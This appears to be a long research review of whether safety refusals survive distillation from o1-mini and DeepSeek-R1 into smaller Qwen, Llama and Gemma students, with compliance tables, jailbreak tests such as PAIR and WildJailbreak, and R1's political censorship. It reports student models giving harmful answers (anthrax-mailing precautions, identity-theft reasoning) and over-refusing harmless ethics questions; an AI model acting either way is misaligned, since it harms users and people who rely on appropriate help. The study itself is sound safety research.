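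Well over half of Qwen3-8B's rise came from the same three languages, where harmful compliance went from 8.0% to 14.1%. Before training, 87% of its Swahili replies were invalid. After training, that share was about ten points lower, and the share of unsafe replies was higher by a similar amount. So in Swahili the student may not have lost any refusals, but instead learned to write intelligible sentences, some of which were harmful. This explanation doesn't fit Gemma-2-2B, whose harmful compliance rose by at least 14 points in high-, medium- and low-resource languages alike.

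### Three proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues blame three things together: the kind of replies o1-mini gave, weaknesses that the students inherited from it, and forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the replies most directly. Many of o1-mini's safe replies were careful partial answers instead of refusals. Gemma-3-12B-IT, used as a classifier, put 57.2% of the replies in a "simple" category of plain refusals, 33.1% in a "boundary" category of replies that are technically safe but engage closely with a harmful subject, and 9.7% in neither. Zhang and colleagues call these counts rough. The boundary category also includes lists and maths questions, and the simple category includes any reply that avoids deep discussion, so it may contain some short answers.

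Many of the partial answers are due to the prompts. Many XSafety prompts don't ask for anything harmful, although Zhang and colleagues call them jailbreak prompts. Examples from Wang and colleagues include a user who feels that life has no meaning, a claim that Asians are bad at sports, and a question about which of two ways of keeping warm is unsafe. A flat refusal would be a poor reply to any of these. MultiJail consists of outright harmful requests, such as how to hide self-harm. The student models were therefore trained on many prompts that a good model would engage with, then tested on prompts that it should mostly refuse.

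Zhang and colleagues took the idea that such material is risky from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), which showed that a small set of harmless examples can considerably weaken a safety-trained model. Jahan and Sun probably saw the same kind of damage with ordinary medical answers, except that here more than half of the training replies were refusals.

The claim about inherited weaknesses is that distillation magnifies a teacher's rare lapses, as some research has found for gender bias. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Some of o1-mini's 28,000 training replies may well have been unsafe, because the classifier's "neither" category includes replies that comply with a harmful request. Removing only the unsafe replies and retraining would have tested the claim.

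The paper describes forgetting as the most significant cause of the weakened refusals: training on a narrow task erases what a model knew before. Its evidence is a drop in scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Llama-3-8B fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, Gemma-2-2B from 60.6% to 53.0% and Qwen3-8B from 92.1% to 87.5%. But training on another model's text can harm mathematical ability even without safety data. A LessWrong post, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, describes students that mostly kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on an instruction-following test, though some did much worse on maths that needs long reasoning. The lower GSM8K scores are therefore evidence of lost ability, but they don't establish that forgetting weakened the refusals.

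### Training on the plain refusals alone

To test the effect of the partial answers, Zhang and colleagues retrained the three main students on only the replies in the "simple" category. They report a drop of 6.67 points for Llama, a drop of 1.71 for Qwen and a rise of 6.98 for Gemma, all measured from the starting models rather than from the students trained on all the replies.

| Starting model | Before distillation | All replies | Plain refusals only | Share, all replies | Share, plain refusals only |
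|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | −8.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | −1.0 | 0.64 |

Compared with the first students, harmful compliance was lower by 8.0 points for Llama, 9.6 for Gemma and 4.3 for Qwen. Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started and about two-thirds of the way to o1-mini's level.

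The maths scores hardly recovered. Llama scored 61.5% on GSM8K, slightly worse than the first student, and Qwen scored 87.7%. Both became safer despite losing about as much mathematical ability as before. Whatever damaged their maths was evidently not enough to damage their refusals, so forgetting is less likely to be the main cause in these two models.

Gemma, by contrast, even after training on plain refusals, complied with more than twice as many harmful prompts as it had at the start. Partial answers can therefore account for at most 9.6 points of its 16.6-point rise, and the remaining 7 points are hard to explain. Forgetting is a reasonable guess, and the "simple" category may also have contained enough short answers to raise compliance somewhat.

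The rerun changed more than the proportion of partial answers. If it used every plain refusal, the training set shrank from 28,190 examples to 16,115 and also lost the "neither" group, including any unsafe replies from o1-mini. Zhang and colleagues did not train a student on 16,115 randomly chosen replies, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from having less data. The removed replies were probably also the least like the students' own writing, because long, balanced discussions vary more between safety-trained models than one-line refusals do. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning does most of its damage when the answers are unfamiliar.

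A more serious problem for measuring transfer is that the rerun taught the students very little about *which* requests o1-mini refuses, because nearly every training prompt now came with a refusal. A student could fit that data by refusing anything that sounded sensitive, and it would score well on MultiJail, where almost every prompt should be refused. A Llama student that refused everything would have a share of 1.33, better than complete transfer. The share of 0.70 is therefore good evidence that Llama became safer on this test, but only weak evidence that it adopted o1-mini's policy.

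Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the students refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics. The GSM8K scores rule out a student that refuses everything, but not one that refuses too often on sensitive topics. They also give no invalid rates for the rerun, although Llama's lower harmful compliance had earlier come with more incoherent replies. Finally, they did not train a control student on stock refusals from another source, so a few template sentences might have worked just as well as o1-mini's refusals.

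### Why the partial answers were hard to copy

Two of the published examples suggest what went wrong. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and lower unemployment, but argued that nobody could separate them from a genocidal regime. The Gemma student opened with a similar caution, then listed ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including antisemitism. When a user asked in Korean about sending anthrax by post, o1-mini refused outright, but the Llama student recommended gloves and other precautions and ended with a warning against illegal acts.

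In both cases the student copied the style of a careful answer but not the judgement about when to give one. Two chosen examples can't establish a pattern, and Zhang and colleagues don't show how the starting models answered the same prompts. Llama might have given the anthrax advice anyway, since it already complied with one in eight harmful prompts.

Still, there is a plausible mechanism. The student is trained on sensitive prompts, each followed by a few hundred words of measured discussion, without o1-mini's hidden reasoning. It has to infer from examples why o1-mini discussed one subject and refused the next. Where the starting model would have declined and o1-mini engaged, training has its strongest effect on the opening words, which directly raises the chance that the student will start answering a sensitive question. A small model may then not be able to control the rest of the answer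 as o1-mini does.

A developer could instead try to supply the missing reasoning. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) did this with open-weight teachers, mostly versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They showed each teacher a written safety policy along with the prompt, collected its reasoning and reply, and filtered the results for safety. They then trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on the remaining reasoning and replies, without showing them the policy.

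The written reasoning did not make the transfer reliable. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies but did not consistently produce safer students. For many prompts where a student gave an unsafe reply on a single try, more than half of eight tries were safe. Unsafe replies tended to stay closer to the starting model in both token probabilities and internal activations. When Pathmanathan and Huang picked, from eight replies, the one whose activations were least like the starting model's, harmful compliance fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests.

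They conclude that the unsafe replies are left over from the starting model. That may be true of their students, but it doesn't explain Gemma-2-2B well, because that model gave few unsafe replies until Zhang and colleagues trained it. Together, the two studies suggest that a student can give unsafe replies either because it retains the starting model's behavior or because training makes it less likely to refuse, and that training on more of the teacher's text does not reliably prevent either problem.

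Even when a student learns to refuse harmful prompts, further fine-tuning may weaken those refusals. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a student that learned from a safer model on text the student had not written complied with 0.31% of harmful prompts at first, but with 15.47% after further fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune their safer Llama and Qwen students again, so nobody knows whether their safety gains would last.

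### Would the teacher's probabilities help?

Zhang and colleagues had expected that logit distillation might succeed where text had failed, but they changed their minds because of a concurrent study, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, submitted anonymously to ICLR 2026. They report that it found response and logit distillation both made students less safe, and that the loss of safety was 50% greater with logits. The anonymous authors attributed this to students becoming less certain about individual tokens on safety tests, and to unexpected shifts in meaning.

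This second-hand summary omits the models, the training prompts and the rates behind the 50%, so it doesn't show whether logits are worse in general. The results from Budathoki and colleagues are less uniform, since the teacher's probabilities added a large loss only in Llama. All of their training data was harmless. A teacher's probabilities could be more useful on requests that are borderline for it than on ordinary instructions, but as far as these accounts show, neither study separates the two cases.

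## Harmful requests and students trained on reasoning traces

The students of o1-mini were trained on its answers but not its reasoning, which OpenAI hides. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, writes out its full reasoning, or trace, before each answer. Anyone who distils R1 can train a student on both the traces and the answers.

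If $z$ is the trace and $y$ the answer to a prompt $x$, the probability that a model $p$ gives to a whole reply is $p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$. Its divergence from another model $q$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x) \,\|\, q(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, z) \,\|\, q(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this identity to argue that training on traces can change a model a great deal, even if the model would still give the same answer after any particular trace. Suppose a model always refuses once it has noted in its trace that a request is illegal. If training makes it note this less often, it will refuse less often. Traces are also usually much longer than answers, so they supply most of the tokens the student learns from.

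### What the R1-Distill models started from

DeepSeek made the six smaller R1-Distill models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output, and did no reinforcement learning on them afterwards. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that R1 itself had a late stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and that DeepSeek documents no such training for the distilled models.

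Pathmanathan and Huang list the starting models. The last column of the table is based on the models' names, since Qwen and Meta add "Instruct" to the names of versions they have trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Student | Starting model | Training before distillation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pretraining only |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretraining only |
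| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Pretraining only |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruction and safety training |

Five of the six students therefore had little refusal policy before distillation. If they refuse harmful requests consistently afterward, they most likely learned to do so from R1's text, although pretraining data can also contain refusals by other chatbots. Only the 70B student can be used to study how distillation affects an existing refusal policy.

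Safety studies often compare all six R1-Distill models with Instruct models. This comparison is useful for someone choosing between, say, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But those two models were trained separately from the same base model, so a difference between them doesn't show what distillation did.

### Harmful requests in Chinese and English

Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom, a telecoms company, made such a comparison in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese safety test that includes risky questions a model should decline. The published percentages fit 463 such questions, 197 about discrimination and 266 about what the test calls violations of values, such as promoting violence or ethnic hatred.

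Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation weakened safety. The average refusal rate was 60.7% for the Instruct models and 59.4% for the students, and the share of replies that gave responsible guidance was 55.6% against 50.7%. The share of harmful replies was lower for the students, however, at 3.1% against 5.6%. For five of the six pairs, the "before" model is one that DeepSeek did not start from. The 70B pair is the exception:

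| Llama-3.3-70B on CHiSafetyBench | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, all questions | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Refusals, discrimination | 25.9% | 19.8% |
| Refusals, violations of values | 72.2% | 81.2% |
| Harmful replies, all questions | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Total refusals rose by only 12, because they rose by 24 on questions about values but fell by 12 on questions about discrimination. Training therefore did not simply preserve or weaken the starting policy. The fall on discrimination is small enough to be chance in a single model, but all six students refused fewer of those questions than their Instruct counterparts, by 2.5 to 9.1 points, which a common teacher would explain. Zhang, Lei and colleagues don't give R1's own refusal rates on these questions, so we can't calculate how far the 70B student moved towards R1.

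The other five students refused between 59% and 63% of the questions, a high rate for models that had little or no refusal training before DeepSeek fine-tuned them. They probably learned most of this behavior from R1's text.

The same students did much worse on harmful requests in English. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on StrongReject, a set of 313 direct harmful requests. Harmful compliance was 82.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 63.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 54.0% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In the Chinese test, the last two had given harmful replies to only 3.0% of questions. On another set of harmful prompts, Kini and colleagues found compliance of about 80% for R1-Distill students and 20% for Instruct models.

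It would be a mistake to put this contrast down to language. A model can discuss a question about an ethnic stereotype without refusing and still do no harm, but it can hardly do so when someone asks for working malware. The judges differed as well. Still, the English results are roughly what one would expect from students of R1. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite a test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench. Five of these students had no earlier policy to fall back on where R1's was weak. (They also refuse some political questions, which is a separate matter.)

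### A decision in the opening sentence

The first words of an ordinary chat model's reply usually determine whether it will refuse, but in a reasoning model the outcome could be settled at any point in the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for that point in four open-weight models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

Each model wrote five traces for each of 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, and then five answers per trace. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, scores varied much less within one trace than across all five. The variation would have been the same if the decision to comply or refuse were settled before the reasoning began, so the trace does affect the outcome.

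To find which sentence in a trace decided the outcome, Yamaguchi and colleagues picked 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended almost entirely on which trace the model wrote. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish each shortened trace ten times. The first sentence often determined the outcome with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the outcome became fixed gradually over the whole trace with GPT-OSS-20B.

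One prompt asked for help with identity theft and stolen credit cards. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B's trace opened with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average score over 15 completions was 0.98. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0.00. The two openings contain nearly the same facts, but the first presents the question as the model's own puzzle and the second presents it as someone else's request.

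Yamaguchi and colleagues then gave the same openings to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the scores were 1.00 and 0.13. The two students' scores differed more for some openings (one scored 0.18 with the Llama student and 0.58 with the Qwen student), but their reactions were surprisingly similar for models from different families. The researchers suggest that both students learned the association from R1. That is plausible, but they report no such test on a model without R1's training, and any model might continue solving a puzzle after its own first sentence has introduced one.

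The difference from GPT-OSS-20B may come from how each model learned to reason about safety. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall safety rules in its trace, then rewarded it using a judge that had access to the rules. DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models only to reproduce R1's text, so nothing in their training rewarded them for reaching the right decision after a bad start. This is a guess, because the models also differ in size, design and training data.

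The 32 prompts show that a student's policy can be inconsistent from one try to the next on the same prompt, as well as from topic to topic. Because they are extreme cases by design, they can't be used to estimate how often an R1-Distill model wavers like this. A tester who collects one reply per prompt would see scattered refusals and answers and might mistake them for a mixture of two models' rules.

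### Refused ethics questions and answered news questions

Kini and colleagues compared four R1-Distill students with Instruct models of the same family and size. The students seemed to refuse too many harmless questions and too few that they couldn't answer reliably. The researchers first asked the models to label harmless moral scenarios of a sentence or two, such as telling a frightened little brother that the dentist was going to hurt, as "wrong" or "not wrong". The students refused 32.00% of these and the Instruct models 0.52%. The researchers also asked about news from August to December 2025, after every model's knowledge cutoff, where declining is usually the better reply. The students declined 8.15% of these questions and the Instruct models 24.52%.

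Both Instruct averages include a Qwen3-4B model that has no distilled counterpart. Without it they are 0.65% and 26.74%, which changes little.

| Family and size | Ethics, Instruct | Ethics, R1-Distill | Recent news, Instruct | Recent news, R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.0% | 49.8% | 29.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 1.5% | 21.4% | 24.4% | 0.4% |
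| Llama 8B | 1.1% | 41.1% | 37.0% | 6.5% |

The ethics column probably overstates refusals, perhaps by a lot. Kini and colleagues do not define a refusal for this test, and several of their results could instead reflect many traces ending without a verdict in the requested form. The students' rate fell to 21.4% with added instructions to ignore human morality, which ought to provoke more refusals, and rose to 73.7% on stories of one to six paragraphs. A different reasoning model in the same study, s1.1-1.5B, counted as refusing every short scenario, but refused none once the prompt included five worked examples. Those examples show how to format an answer, which would be unlikely to overcome a moral objection to the question.

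Lee and colleagues also found very little over-refusal in the same series. XSTest includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and three R1-Distill students refused between 0% and 1.2% of those.

The news result is more reliable because Kini and colleagues counted explicit refusals there. But the students also declined fewer questions from 2023, before the cutoffs, than the matched Instruct models did (5.0% against 11.5%), so they seem more willing to answer factual questions in general. This is possibly because R1's traces mostly work towards an answer, so a student that imitates them sees few examples of giving up.

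Tests with personal data may provide better evidence of a mixture. Kini and colleagues put the personal details of five people into the prompt and asked for one of them, after three examples in which an assistant disclosed such details. The R1-Distill students leaked the data in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the Instruct models. The students refused 14.6% of the time, while the Instruct models almost never did. About a third of the students' replies neither leaked nor refused, so some of the improvement may come from failing to answer.

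The R1-Distill students refused personal-data requests more often than the Instruct models did, and harmful requests less often. This inconsistency matters to anyone who deploys them, but it isn't evidence that a starting policy blended with R1's, since none of the four students began as an Instruct model.

### Teaching a written safety policy

R1's traces were meant mainly to teach reasoning, but a developer can also collect traces to teach safety. OpenAI researchers introduced this as deliberative alignment, in which a model learns from reasoning that applies a written safety policy and then has to respond without seeing the policy. OpenAI's model learned from its own reasoning, while Pathmanathan and Huang used reasoning from other models, as the previous section described. Their experiment is therefore directly relevant to transfer between models.

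The study used seven teachers (six R1-Distill models and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) and six students, all Instruct models with some refusal training. The prompts came from STAR-41K, a set of harmful and harmless requests sorted by type of risk. For each prompt, the teacher had to use the policy for that type of risk to decide whether to refuse, give a safe partial answer or comply. Llama Guard filtered the results.

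The table gives harmful compliance on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 test prompts, for three of the teachers. The published results do not include a starting rate for the Gemma student.

| Student | Before | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as teacher | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher | R1-Distill-Llama-8B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1% | 26.4% | 21.9% | 26.5% |
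| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8% | 20.0% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4% | 22.2% | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | not given | 18.2% | 24.3% | 41.0% |

Most students became safer, but the size of the improvement is hard to predict. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was the teacher for both the safest and the least safe student in the table. Qwen2.5-7B barely changed on this test with any of the three teachers, though it improved on the two other tests that Pathmanathan and Huang used. With a fourth teacher, the Llama student's compliance on WildJailbreak rose to 44.1%, more than double its starting rate.

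Pathmanathan and Huang call this unreliability a gap between teacher and student. More surprisingly, all the students in the table ended up safer than their teachers normally are. When Lee and colleagues tested the same three teachers on WildJailbreak without showing them any policy, also with Llama Guard as judge, harmful compliance was between 49.7% and 53.2%.

Measured against the teacher's normal behaviour, the share of the gap closed can even come out negative. For Qwen2.5-14B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B as teacher it is

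$$g = \frac{9.8 - 35.4}{49.7 - 35.4} \approx -1.8$$

The student learned from filtered replies that the teacher wrote when given a safety policy. Comparing the student with the teacher's normal behaviour makes transfer appear to have failed, but that is the wrong comparison. A better one would be with the teacher's rate on WildJailbreak when given the policy, which Pathmanathan and Huang do not report.

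The same could happen with a proprietary teacher. If a developer puts a safety policy into every prompt to the teacher, the student might refuse according to the developer's rules, and only partly according to those of the company that made the teacher. However, the developer usually could not get the teacher's full reasoning traces.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears because Llama Guard both filtered the training data and judged the tests. A student could have learned to write replies that Llama Guard in particular accepts. The improvement was also tested with PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording a harmful request. PAIR succeeded on 68% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 18% after the training. For Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate fell only from 88% to 68%.

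### Whether unsafe replies come from the starting model

Pathmanathan and Huang blame the remaining unsafe replies on the starting model. Their evidence is how closely the student follows it over a whole prompt and reply of $L$ tokens:

$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\|\, p_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big)$$

This average was lower for unsafe replies, but activations at the last token separated safe replies from unsafe ones more cleanly. The method that lowered harmful compliance by 28% to 35% therefore uses activations to choose among eight replies.

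Two of their comparisons make the idea more convincing. When they chose the reply the student was most certain of, harmful compliance rose by 46% to 87%, depending on the test, so the unsafe replies were not due to low confidence. When they applied their method to ordinary Instruct models, with the pretrained versions as the starting point, it lowered compliance by at most 2.3%. The pattern seems to come from training on reasoning rather than from fine-tuning in general. It also persisted after a further round of reinforcement learning, when the method lowered compliance by 22% to 48%.

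Choosing replies this way lowered scores on school maths by about 8% and on a knowledge test by about 11%.

But similarity to the starting model doesn't prove inheritance. A safe reply in this experiment typically includes reasoning about the relevant policy, which the starting model would rarely write, so it is bound to diverge strongly from that model. A plain harmful answer reads more like the starting model's ordinary answers, so it would score as similar even if the starting model used to refuse that request. An obvious check is to count how many of the prompts that a student answered harmfully had also drawn a harmful answer from its starting model, but Pathmanathan and Huang don't report that count. When the Llama student's compliance rose from 18.7% to 44.1%, at least a quarter of all the prompts must have switched from a safe reply to an unsafe one after training, which retained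 habits can't easily explain.

### One teacher's traces in several students

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of making reasoning models safer, including some that train students on a larger model's traces. Of these, SafeChain uses DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers, filtered for safety, and STAR-1 uses just 1,000 examples in which a larger teacher reasoned from a safety policy. The students were Qwen3 models, made by Alibaba, and R1-Distill models. The table shows their compliance with harmful requests on StrongReject.

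| Student | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 41.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 39.0% | 1.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6% | 54.6% | 47.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.0% | 46.3% | 3.5% |

Training on R1's traces made the careful Qwen3 models far more compliant and the permissive R1-Distill models somewhat less so. Compliance rates for the three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 4.5% to 63.6% before training and from 39.0% to 54.6% afterwards. Their rates also drew closer together on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, though by much less. This is roughly what one would expect if the traces moved every student towards the same compliance rate, regardless of where it started.

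Traces from a different teacher might have had a similar effect, since almost any fine-tuning on another model's text can make a careful model less careful, and a permissive model can improve with almost any set of safe replies. Lee and colleagues did not test this by changing the teacher while keeping the SafeChain prompts and filter the same. STAR-1 did better on StrongReject, but it differs from SafeChain in its prompts and size as well as in its use of a policy.

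### Refusals with and without reasoning

Lee and colleagues' own method, ThinkSafe, does not use an outside teacher. They add an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They collect the reasoning and refusals the student writes, filter them with Llama Guard, and fine-tune the student on them with the instruction removed. For harmless prompts, they use the student's normal replies.

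This made it possible to test what the traces contribute by deleting the reasoning from the refusals and leaving everything else unchanged. Lee and colleagues measure safety as the average of three harmful compliance rates and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average was 43.7% before training, 29.5% after training on refusals with reasoning and 44.4% after training on refusals without it, so all the improvement depended on the traces. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost about three-quarters of its improvement without the reasoning. But the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was slightly safer when trained without the traces, at 27.0% instead of 29.6%.

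These students were trained on their own outputs, so the result may not hold for students of a proprietary teacher. If it does, it is bad for developers who can buy only the teacher's final answers, at least when the student is meant to reason.

Stock refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests too. DirectRefusal, another method in the comparison, puts the same fixed thought in front of every refusal. It cut R1-Distill-Llama-8B's harmful compliance on StrongReject from 54.0% to 0.6%, but the model refused half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4%. ThinkSafe kept over-refusal to 1.6% but left StrongReject compliance at 26.5%. The Llama and Qwen students that learned only from o1-mini's plain refusals may also have over-refused.

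### Exchanging traces between Qwen3 and R1-Distill

Lee and colleagues argue that a student's own text is the least disruptive material to train on. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the starting model's replies to a prompt that pass the safety filter, and $p_{\text{start}}^{+}$ its distribution over those replies alone. For any distribution $r$ of safe training replies,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{start}}) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{start}}^{+})$$

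Ruling out unsafe replies makes the first term unavoidable. It is about 0.69 if half of the starting model's replies are safe. The second term is zero only when the training text follows the starting model's own distribution of safe replies, so a teacher with a different style always adds to the total. ThinkSafe's added instruction also adds to it, by an amount that the paper bounds. This result describes the training text and doesn't guarantee that the trained model will keep its abilities.

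To test training across families, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B each generate safety data with the added instruction, then trained each model on the other's data. For safety alone, Qwen3-1.7B's data helped the R1-Distill model more than its own data had, improving its safety figure by 14.3 points instead of 8.0.

Both models got worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B's average score on four maths and science tests fell 22.6 points from 64.9%, although its teacher was about the same size. The same model lost only 3.9 points when trained on SafeChain's traces, which came from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Pathmanathan and Huang saw a similar effect with weak teachers. Their Qwen2.5-14B student solved 77.4% of school maths problems after learning from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but 44.2% after learning from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In both studies, training on traces meant to teach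 safety also changed how well the students solved problems.

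## DeepSeek-R1's political refusals in its Qwen and Llama students

Refusals on Chinese politics are easier to trace to a teacher model than refusals to write malware, because nearly all safety-trained models refuse to write malware. DeepSeek-R1 declines or deflects many questions that American models answer, such as what happened when the Chinese army cleared Tiananmen Square in 1989. If a Llama model starts to decline these questions after training on R1's text, the refusals probably did not come from Llama's developer, Meta.

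In early 2025, DeepSeek's models censored far more politically sensitive questions than models from Anthropic and OpenAI did. Perplexity, an AI search company, tested several models on such questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that R1 censored about 85% of them and that DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 73%. The rates were 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0% for GPT-4o.

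Qwen students are a less clean test than Llama students of whether refusals came from DeepSeek-R1, because Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is also Chinese. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* gives an example in which Qwen2.5-32B refused a question that was sensitive in China but answered a similar one about France. Political refusals have also become less specific to DeepSeek. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes heavy censorship in recent models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax.

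DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models from the original R1, released in January 2025. According to data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, cited in China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), R1's May 2025 update was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release up to then. A student distilled from that update might learn more political refusals than the students discussed here.

### Global and local censorship

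Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, distinguish global from local censorship by comparing R1 with a set of reference models. They count a refusal as global if the reference models also refuse, and as local if R1 refuses or avoids a proper answer while the others respond normally. They attribute local censorship to the policies or political position of a model's developer.

In its local censorship, R1 leaves its reasoning section empty, then either refuses outright or gives a stock statement favourable to China. When Naseh and colleagues asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification was certain. Stock statements made up 97.3% of the censored replies they collected, and outright refusals made up the other 2.7%. A test that looks only for phrases such as "I cannot"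 would therefore miss nearly all of R1's political censorship.

To find questions, Naseh and colleagues began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but had been archived by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive subject from these articles, and GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about them. The researchers also searched about 85 million Reddit posts and about 85 million Twitter posts for clear English questions on the same subjects.

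They then discarded every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe or harmful. They needed this step because an existing public set of prompts on Chinese politics contained many harmful requests, and o3-mini-high censored about 83% of the set. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it censored, nine-tenths of which came from Reddit and Twitter.

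These are close to ideal disagreement prompts for testing whether a Llama student has taken on R1's refusals. The set contains no questions that a Llama model refuses and R1 answers, so it can't be used to test whether the student has kept its own refusals.

R1 censored 100% of the prompts in the set because the researchers selected only prompts that it censored. It also censored most of the new questions that GPT-4.1 wrote, 30 for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to a famine around 1960. R1 censored 99.6% of the 10,030 prompts when they were translated into Chinese, but only 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

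### Fifteen to thirty prompts in ten thousand

Naseh and colleagues gave the same 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek's six official students. Each student's total is the share of prompts it censored in any form.

| Student | No reasoning, then censored | Some reasoning, then censored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
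| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

These rates amount to about 15 to 30 prompts per student. DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4% of the same prompts, so the students were far less restrictive than either of the two larger DeepSeek models.

The few refusals closely resemble R1's. Most were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. In one, a user asked how questions about the square affected "virtual citizen credits". The student introduced itself in its reasoning section as DeepSeek-R1, an assistant from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then refused. Its refusal matched, word for word, the one R1 gave when Naseh and colleagues asked about the square's historical significance.

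A Qwen or Llama starting model would have had little reason to call itself DeepSeek-R1, so the self-introduction almost certainly came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning data. Naseh and colleagues think the data may also have included a few censored replies, which would explain the refusal, but they could not check this.

They did not test the starting models on these prompts, but this matters less than one might expect. If a student censors $s$ per cent of the prompts, its starting model censors $b$ per cent and R1 censors all of them, the share of the gap closed is

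$$g = \frac{s - b}{100 - b} \le \frac{s}{100}$$

Since $s$ is at most 0.30, the share can't exceed 0.003, however much the starting model censored. It would be negative if the starting model had censored more than the student. The transfer in this test therefore can't be large, whatever the missing scores are.

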